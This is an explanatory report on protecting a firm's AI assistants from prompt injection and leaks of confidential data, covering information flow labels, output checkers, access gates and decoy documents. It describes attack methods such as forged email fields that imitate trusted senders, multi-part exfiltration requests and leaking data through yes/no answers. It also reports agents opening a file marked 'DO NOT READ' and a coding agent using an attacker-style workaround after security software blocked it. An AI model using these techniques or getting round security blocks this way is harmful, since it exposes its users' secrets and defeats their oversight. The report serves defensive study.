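The user now asks the same agent to tell a supplier that the office closes at noon on Friday. The message contains nothing from the budget, but the agent's context is still Confidential, so the software blocks this email too. Labels only rise during a session, a problem known as label creep, so after a morning's work an agent may be unable to write to anyone outside the firm.

The software can't safely make an exception just because the message looks harmless. Anything in a model's context may influence what it writes, and a hijacked agent could hide a budget figure in the closing time.

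The simplest remedy is to clear the context before an unrelated task. Costa and colleagues also mention research on finding the messages that influenced an answer and regenerating the answer from those alone, which can justify a lower label. Their own system, FIDES, is designed to keep data with restrictive labels out of the context.

### FIDES

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, alongside its confidentiality label. Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Joan asked for a summary of her morning's mail, FIDES could handle the stranger's message like this:

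1. The software labels the body of the message untrusted and stores it under a variable name. The planning model, which chooses the agent's actions, sees only the name.
2. The planner passes the name to a second model that has no tools, and that model writes the summary. The stranger's text can distort the summary but can't make this model search or send anything.
3. If the planner has to read the stored text itself, the software adds the text's labels to the planner's context.
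4. Before each tool call, fixed code compares the labels with the policy for that tool and stops the call if they don't satisfy it.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The other lets data go only to recipients who may read it. A cautious firm could require every such action to satisfy both policies. A firm that allowed actions satisfying either policy would still stop the stranger, whose attack fails both. It would also let Joan send the offer to the bank, even if the bank wasn't on the list of readers, because the instruction was her own.

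The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injected instructions. With checks, neither that agent nor FIDES carried out any. These counts leave out cases the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. Hiding untrusted text was not enough by itself, since FIDES without checks carried out 21.

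The cost shows in how many tasks the agents finished when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policies let many tools run on untrusted data and the added mechanism mostly confused GPT-4o. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some failures were by design, because several banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which an attacker would also want it to do.

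The zero follows almost directly from the labels, so it is less impressive than it looks. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. Tarnbeck can't know which fields an attacker will choose, though it could treat everything from outside as untrusted and accept more blocked tasks. The researchers also don't claim that FIDES stops leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the data.

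### Fewer approvals

Measuring only task completion may understate the value of this kind of defence. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that many real agents already stop for a person's approval before any consequential action. An agent that tracks labels needs to stop only when an action fails the policy.

In AgentDojo tests with the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without needing a single approval. Adding labels and checks raised that to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. A new version called Prudentia, which tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%.

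With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across its completed tasks and FIDES needed about 37. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7% for FIDES. The study optimistically assumes that people approve legitimate actions and reject malicious ones, but they probably do this more reliably when an agent asks for approval less often.

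Developers can already try FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the feature in May. The toolkit has its own confidentiality levels, so Tarnbeck's developer would have to translate "Highly Confidential" into one of them. Label creep remains a stated limitation. Once an untrusted message enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the message.

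### FLOWSEAL

An outsider can also get secrets out of an agent through cleverly designed requests that contain no injected command. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) devised three such approaches in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. In the first, the outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared page. In the second, the outsider asks it to tidy a list of true and false entries about somebody, and the entries that remain reveal the truth. In the third, the outsider splits the request between an email, which asks for a one-word reply, and a shared page, which asks for the details.

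FLOWSEAL, their defence, labels sensitive records by owner and puts fixed code between the agent and every tool that writes or shares. The code lets data go to recipients the owner trusts and stops it from going to those on a blacklist. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records the agent has read and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". The notice about Friday's closing time would probably pass, so FLOWSEAL avoids much of the label creep.

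The table compares the share of sensitive items that leaked under FLOWSEAL with the share that leaked under a long prompt telling the agent to check identity and obtain consent.

| Outsider's approach | Careful prompt | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| A shared page to fill in | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| A list to tidy | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| A request split between email and a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The paper's text gives one figure as 38.5% instead of 43.8%, but the conclusion is the same either way. FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best prompt-based defence's 75.9%.

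FLOWSEAL did much worse when disclosure was the right outcome. When the data's owner was willing to consent, it delivered only 32.7% of the requested records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences tested, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. If the same happened at Tarnbeck, about two in three proper requests to send the lawyer a confidential document would fail.

Much also depends on the model that checks the outgoing text. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that let everything through, 24.9% of items leaked to the shared page. With a rule that blocked everything sent to unknown recipients, the agent finished no harmless tasks. Their proof that protected data can't reach an outsider doesn't cover mistakes by this model.

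FLOWSEAL leaves prompt injection out of scope, so its results don't directly apply to Joan's hijacked assistant. The fixed code should still intercept a hijacked agent's emails. But the checking model reads the text of each email, where an attacker might be able to put instructions for the model.

### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

In the algorithm published in the FIDES paper, the model proposes a tool call, ordinary code checks the call against the policy, and the program aborts if the check fails. A fooled model can still propose a forbidden email, but the code stops it from being sent. This contradicts Shim and colleagues, who write that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would leave FIDES open to their attacks.

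Shim and colleagues didn't test whether the attacks work on FIDES, partly because it was incompatible with their benchmarks. The shared-page attack should fail under suitable labels, because an outsider wrote the page and isn't permitted to read the secret. The list attack is harder to judge, because the agent reveals the secret through what it deletes, and Costa and colleagues don't promise to stop leaks through an agent's choice of actions.

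To let harmless messages through, FLOWSEAL has to rely more than FIDES does on a model's judgement at the point where data leaves.

### Privacy Conductor

FIDES and FLOWSEAL mainly enforce the writing rule, while Privacy Conductor, the design by Thornton and colleagues, enforces the reading rule. A gate made of fixed code between the model and the firm's documents passes on only what the person asking is allowed to see. It decides based on that person's role, their relationship to the subject of the document, and the document's label. It ignores the wording of the request, so rephrasing the request cannot widen access.

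The researchers tested the gate on every pairing of 24 people and 105 invented clinical documents, 2,520 decisions in all. With labels written by hand, it permitted 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required.

The next test had a model label each document once, and the gate used those labels to decide what to release. The models judged sensitivity fairly well but matched the hand-written list of permitted roles for only 23–80% of documents. As a result, the gate released 9 to 64 documents that the policy withheld and refused 26 to 100 that the policy allowed.

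When models labelled the same documents five times with the same request, between 13 and 124 decisions changed, depending on the model. Taking a majority vote of the five rounds didn't reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote produced 66 wrongful releases, more than any single round. Thornton and colleagues conclude that a document's contents don't determine who should read it, so an accountable person has to decide.

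The study reports no attack success rate because it assumes everyone acts in good faith. A hijacked assistant could still get Offer terms.docx through the gate, because Joan is allowed to read it. Tarnbeck would need something like FIDES to control where the price goes next.

### When the labels are wrong

If a label is wrong, these systems carry the error forward. Had the budget in the worked example been marked Public, the label on the agent's context would have risen only to Internal, and a colleague without access to the budget could have received the summary.

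A missing label is the most common case at Tarnbeck, and its effect depends on the software's default. Privacy Conductor refuses anything its policy doesn't clearly permit. According to Microsoft's documentation, Agent Framework treats data from a tool with no label as untrusted and public, so that a forgotten label "fails closed rather than open". The announcement in May, however, described the default as trusted and public.

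The documentation is right about integrity but not about confidentiality. If Joan's notes of the bank call came through a tool with no label, they would default to public, the most permissive level, and the confidentiality check wouldn't protect them. The integrity check might still stop a hijacked assistant from emailing them, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from emailing them by mistake. Tarnbeck could choose a stricter default, but the system would then treat many ordinary files as secret.

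Overly strict labels do more harm here than under a rule that blocks single files, because one such label restricts the whole session. Suppose staff wrongly mark 1% of ordinary files Highly Confidential, and the agent reads 20 ordinary files in a session. The chance that at least one is mislabelled is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. One wrongly marked canteen rota could stop the agent from writing to a supplier for the rest of the day.

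### Forged data

An attacker may be able to forge the information a model uses to decide what to trust. When an agent reads email, it receives a structured list with fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail system fills in the sender, but whoever wrote the message controls the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that text in the body can imitate the structure around it, so that the model sees another message from someone Joan trusts.

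Ordinary software follows the format exactly, so it wouldn't make this mistake. Models interpret the format loosely, and even poor imitations of it fooled them. Across six models from late 2025, the attack worked in 31–43% of cases with data in a common structured format and in 33–100% with web pages. It also worked against real products, including Claude Code and Codex, whose makers have acknowledged the reports.

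The attack gets past many defences because it doesn't need to give the agent instructions. The agent carries on with the user's task but uses false information. On a modified version of AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time without any added defence, whereas forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. The benchmark's injected instructions were fixed, so an attacker who adapted them might succeed more often.

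| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting each tool | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict information flow control | 0% | 36.5% |

The last row shows CaMeL, a system similar to FIDES, in its strictest setting. In its normal setting, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded, because CaMeL dropped the untrusted label when its second model extracted a value from a message. Choi and colleagues reported this as a bug. Information flow control can stop forged data, but a single step that drops labels can undo much of the protection.

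The researchers forged senders, authors, identifiers and records of earlier actions. They didn't test sensitivity labels, but the same method could plausibly make a model act as if a search had returned Offer terms.docx with the label Public. Models already tend to rely on a public header or a corrupted list of readers.

A forged label of this kind should fool only the model, because fixed code that reads the label from Tarnbeck's labelling system would still get "Highly Confidential". The protection fails if the code instead reads the label from text the model wrote or from a file the attacker can edit.

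False data can also misdirect a legitimate message, such as the contract Joan wants to send to the lawyer. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that work across several requests, classifies this as an attack on the flow of data, because the attacker supplies only the destination while the agent follows the user's plan. FIDES can require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the body of the message. A list of permitted readers would also keep the contract from being sent to the false address, unless that address was on the list.

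### Who may release the data?

Tarnbeck sometimes needs to send confidential data out, so someone must be able to authorise declassification. The software should check through the sign-in system that the approval comes from someone the firm has authorised to give it. The agent may request declassification but shouldn't approve it.

The decision also cannot depend on anything the agent has read, since an attacker may have written it. Even when an email quotes a genuine approval, the software should treat the quote only as a reason to look for the approval in Tarnbeck's own records. Computer scientists use the term "robust declassification" for the general requirement that an attacker's input must not influence what gets released.

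Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users lower the confidentiality label on data but decided against it, because whether a release is proper depends so much on the situation. Instead, they have users approve each action. If a director approves sending the draft contract to the lawyer, the approval covers only that message, and the file keeps its label.

They do let a user endorse untrusted data, which means the system treats it as trusted from then on. If a colleague emails Joan a list of ten jobs, she can endorse the email once instead of giving ten separate approvals. But endorsing the stranger's message would give its instructions the same standing as her own, so she needs to see who sent an email before she endorses it.

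Attackers can also target the approval screen. In the attacks by Choi and colleagues, coding agents asked users to approve harmful commands and gave reasons drawn from the forged data. A user who trusted those reasons would probably have agreed. Tarnbeck's software should therefore build the screen from its own records and leave out the model's explanation of why the message is safe.

FIDES can restrict the second model to a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit of information, and a policy can treat such a small answer less strictly. That is sensible for a single question, but twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to find a price of up to £1 billion to the nearest £1,000. A policy that released yes-or-no answers about Offer terms.docx would therefore have to count them and limit the total.

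## Should labels be hidden from the assistant, or placed on decoys?

Tarnbeck should probably keep labels out of its assistant's search results and show them to the model only when it opens a file. Nobody appears to have tested a hijacked assistant with its labels hidden, so the case for this rests on argument. Decoy documents, which raise an alarm when opened, have more experimental support, but nearly all of it comes from experiments with human intruders and with agents that attackers ran themselves.

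### Four ways to handle labels

The label on Offer terms.docx helps an attacker mainly while the assistant is searching and ranking files, but it helps Joan mainly when the model is deciding what to write or send. Tarnbeck has four options.

| What Tarnbeck does | What the attacker loses | What the honest user loses | What titles and content still reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the model every label | Nothing, unless the label makes the model more careful | Nothing | The subject and the secret itself, with the label as confirmation |
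| Shows a label only on files the task needs | The ability to search or sort by label | Warnings before the assistant opens a file, and lists of labelled files | The subject, from the title, and the secret once the assistant opens the file |
| Keeps labels in the enforcing software and gives the model neutral identifiers | The label at every stage | The model's caution, and its ability to explain why software blocked something | The secret, from the text, and the subject too |
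| Leaves labels visible and watches for searches that use them | The chance to search by label unnoticed | Time spent on false alarms | Enough to search by subject and avoid the alarm |

Experiments directly support only the first option, and only for ordinary work. In Wang and colleagues' handoff tests, explicit warnings prevented most leaks. Prudentia, which tells the planning model about labels, finished more tasks without approval than FIDES. Neither result shows how a visible label affects the assistant during an attack.

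At the invented firm with 50,000 files, hiding the labels would reduce the number of valuable files an attacker gets from about 19 to 6, if the attacker had been combining labels with a content search. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because a model can partly reconstruct a label from the text, as software did in the study of diplomatic cables. Hiding a label works best on a file like next year's price list, whose text gives no sign that it is secret, but an honest model also needs the warning most on that kind of file.

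Showing labels only on files the task needs wouldn't work if the model selected those files, because a hijacked model would select all of them. Ordinary code could apply a simpler rule by leaving labels out of search results, refusing to filter by label, and attaching a file's label only when the assistant opens it. Joan's assistant would then see "Highly Confidential" before it wrote a briefing. A hijacked assistant could still open hundreds of files to read their labels, but that would be slower and easier to notice than filtering by label.

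This rule removes any chance that a label in the search results would stop the model from opening the file. That may be a small loss, since at least one agent in *PrivacyPeek* opened a file marked "DO NOT READ". Martin Oakes, the compliance officer, would have to get his list of labelled files from a separate audit tool.

Neutral identifiers suit passwords better than documents. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, keep real passwords and keys in a labelled table that only the tool software reads. The model's text contains planted ones, and nothing in it identifies any string as the real database key. They concede that an attacker could avoid the planted strings if some cue linked a real one to a working tool.

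Software can use a password without revealing to the model what the password opens, but a model can't summarise Offer terms.docx without reading the terms. Calling the file "document 4817" would hide its title only until the assistant opened it. The software would also have to remove the "Highly Confidential" header from the page, and the model could still infer which files have restrictive labels from which ones the software refused to send.

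### Watching for searches that use labels

Mandiant's rule flags people who search for words like "confidential". With an assistant, software can also compare each search with the request that led to it. If Joan asks who serves lunch and her assistant searches for Highly Confidential files, something has probably gone wrong. An attacker who knows about this check can search for "purchase" instead, but monitoring has then kept the attacker from using the label without hiding it from anyone else.

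Nobody appears to have measured how well this comparison works. The closest evidence is about how people search, not the words they use. In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) reasoned that people search narrowly because they know where their own files are, while an intruder using their account searches widely. Software that tracked three simple measures of activity caught every simulated intruder, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%.

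At that rate, a person who worked an eight-hour day without a break would set off two or three false alarms, because the software judged behaviour in two-minute windows and eight hours contain 240 of them. Ben Salem lowered the rate to 0.77% by also checking whether the person had opened a decoy.

### Strangers on a baited computer

Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues (2009), in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, tested decoys on strangers. They set up accounts for three invented users and filled them with 50 to 100 files, using genuine data with the names changed. They added decoys with names such as "stolen passwords", "credit card" and "private data", then posted the login details in online forums as if a novice had accidentally revealed them.

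Twenty visitors arrived in the first week, and almost all of them viewed decoys among their first few files. Five visitors set off an alarm, all by trying to use or change a login they had found in a decoy. The computers lacked the software needed to send an alert when someone opened a decoy.

The five alarms don't amount to a 25% detection rate for thieves, because some of the visitors may only have been curious. The experiment had no honest users, so it couldn't measure false alarms. It also doesn't show that the names attracted anyone, because Bowen and colleagues did not include decoys with dull names for comparison. With so few files to look through, a visitor might soon have opened a decoy whatever its name.

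### Fifty-two owners and forty mock thieves

Ben Salem and Stolfo measured detection and false alarms in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011), and Ben Salem's thesis gives the details. First, 52 computer science students placed decoys on their own computers and kept using the computers for about a week. Then, in each of 40 separate sessions, a participant played a thief looking for financial information on a lab computer with more than 100,000 files.

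| Decoys on the computer | Accidental openings by 13 owners in a week | Openings per 100 decoys | Average time before a mock thief opened a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 2.3 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.3 minutes |

Every mock thief opened a decoy within ten minutes, and 27 of the 40 did so within two. If the true chance of catching a thief in ten minutes were only 90%, the chance of catching all 40 would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The decoys were therefore very reliable against people who didn't know about them.

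Ben Salem concludes that accidental openings rise faster than the number of decoys. This conclusion depends heavily on one student in the last group, who made nine of the 24 openings. Without that student, the group's rate drops to about 3.1 per 100 decoys. Even the lowest rate would be a nuisance in a larger organisation. If each of Tarnbeck's three hundred employees had ten decoys and opened them as often as the students did, the firm would get about 46 false alarms a week.

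A decoy's location affected whether thieves opened it more than its content did. The three decoys they were most likely to open were all on the desktop, in folders called "Important", "Notes" and "Insurance". One of these was a set of medical test results, although the thieves were mostly looking for financial information. They were less likely to open payment receipts stored elsewhere than the one on the desktop, and they never opened nine of the forty decoys.

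The folder name "Important" is the closest thing to a confidentiality label in the experiment, but its effect can't be separated from the effect of its desktop location. Neither study compared the same decoy with and without a marking, so it is unknown whether the word "Confidential" attracts intruders. The finding about location may not apply to assistants, because they mostly find files by searching. About 88% of decoy openings came from browsing folders and only 12% from a search tool.

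### Agents that attackers run themselves

Decoys have also caught AI agents in tests. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, ran 951 simulated attacks on a cloud system. Of the agents that gained full administrative control, 95.9% touched a decoy before their first seriously harmful action. Just telling an agent that there might be decoys reduced the share of attacks that took over the system from 20% to 3%. Tracebit has an interest in these results, but it also admits that AI can quickly spot decoys that look out of place, for example because nobody has opened them for six months.

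Some agents can recognise decoys if told what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that correctly identified decoy computers in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

Decoys also have to be where the attacker is looking. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) first put them beside a web page that leaked a working key. In both sessions with decoys, an agent running on a small model ignored them and used the leaked key to take the protected records. Ghifiardi then removed the leak and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model.

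| What the web page returned | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which software cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to stop the thefts, and the planted key added a way to detect attempts. For Tarnbeck, this suggests a labelled decoy might catch an attacker who searches by label but miss one who asks for the highest price Tarnbeck will pay.

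Suppose the invented firm with 50,000 files adds 20 labelled decoys to its 1,000 labelled files. An attacker who takes 20 labelled files at random has a 33% chance of taking at least one decoy. With 100 decoys, the chance rises to 85%. An attacker who took 20 files at random from all the firm's files would have only a 4% chance of taking one of the 100 decoys. Labelled decoys make it riskier for an attacker to choose files by their labels, provided that the decoys look like the real files.

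### When the agent is Joan's own assistant

A hijacked assistant is harder to catch than an intruder because it also does legitimate work, sometimes in the same task. It reads far more files than Joan does, and may open a decoy during a harmless broad search. The students had a similar problem. They knew which files were decoys, but their media players apparently opened the ones in the music folder while looking for songs.

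Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one it found on the web page, and the software cut it off. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the planted key and did not use it. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) reports that ordinary coding agents also set off detection rules written for human attackers. When security software blocked one agent's attempt to download a harmless installer, the agent tried another method that attackers often use.

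You can tell people which files are decoys, but telling an assistant is risky. Tracebit lets customers teach approved coding agents to avoid decoys, which reduces false alarms. If Joan's assistant had those instructions, it might also avoid the decoys while following the stranger's email. The original researchers wanted the honest user to recognize decoys easily without the thief being able to, but here the same model acts for both.

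Voris, Boggs and Stolfo proposed writing decoys in a foreign language, with tempting names left untranslated, so that staff would recognise them as fake. This would help Joan, but her assistant can probably read the language and might take the decoys as real. A decoy with a false price for the purchase would do harm if the assistant used that price in Joan's briefing for the bank. Tarnbeck's decoys should therefore be about an invented project that the assistant would never need for a legitimate task.

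Decoy tools may cause fewer accidents than decoy documents. *AgentShield* (2026) tries to detect hijacked agents with fake tools, planted credentials and lists of permitted values for a tool's inputs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that any call to a fake tool confirms an injection, because "no benign query path leads to these tool names". This assumes that a model never picks the wrong tool, which is doubtful because an honest agent used a planted key instead of its own. Still, an assistant summarising Joan's mail has much less reason to call a strange tool than to open a file about a purchase.

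### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose the assistants of Tarnbeck's 300 employees each carry out 20 tasks a day. That makes 120,000 innocent tasks in four working weeks, and an attacker hijacks one more task. If *N* innocent tasks each have a chance *f* of raising an alarm, and *A* hijacked tasks each have a chance *d*, the share of alarms that are real is *Ad* ÷ (*Ad* + *Nf*). The rates below are invented.

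| What raises the alarm | Chance in an innocent task | Chance in a hijacked task | False alarms in four weeks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens a decoy | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 120 | 0.7% |
| It opens a decoy, then tries to send something to a new outside address | 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 1.2 | 33% |

With the first rule, staff would investigate about 150 alarms for each real attack and would probably stop paying attention. The stricter rule misses more attacks, but one in three of its alarms is real. Some decoys already offer a similar choice. Thinkst (2026) makes a decoy server for AI tools that can raise an alarm when an agent connects or only when the agent calls one of the server's tools.

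The true rate of innocent openings could be much higher than 1 in 1,000, since agents in *PrivacyPeek* often collected data they didn't need. Tarnbeck could easily measure the rate by planting a few decoys, running its assistants normally for a month and counting the openings without acting on them.

An alarm also has to stop the assistant, because data can leave before anybody reads the alert. In a single cloud test, Ghifiardi's software refused the attacker's request about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy, while an honest client's 100 requests all succeeded. The software was designed to cut an agent off for 15 minutes. With pauses of that length, Tarnbeck would lose 30 hours of assistant time in four weeks under the first rule and 18 minutes under the stricter one. The stricter rule would also require holding the outgoing message until somebody had checked it.
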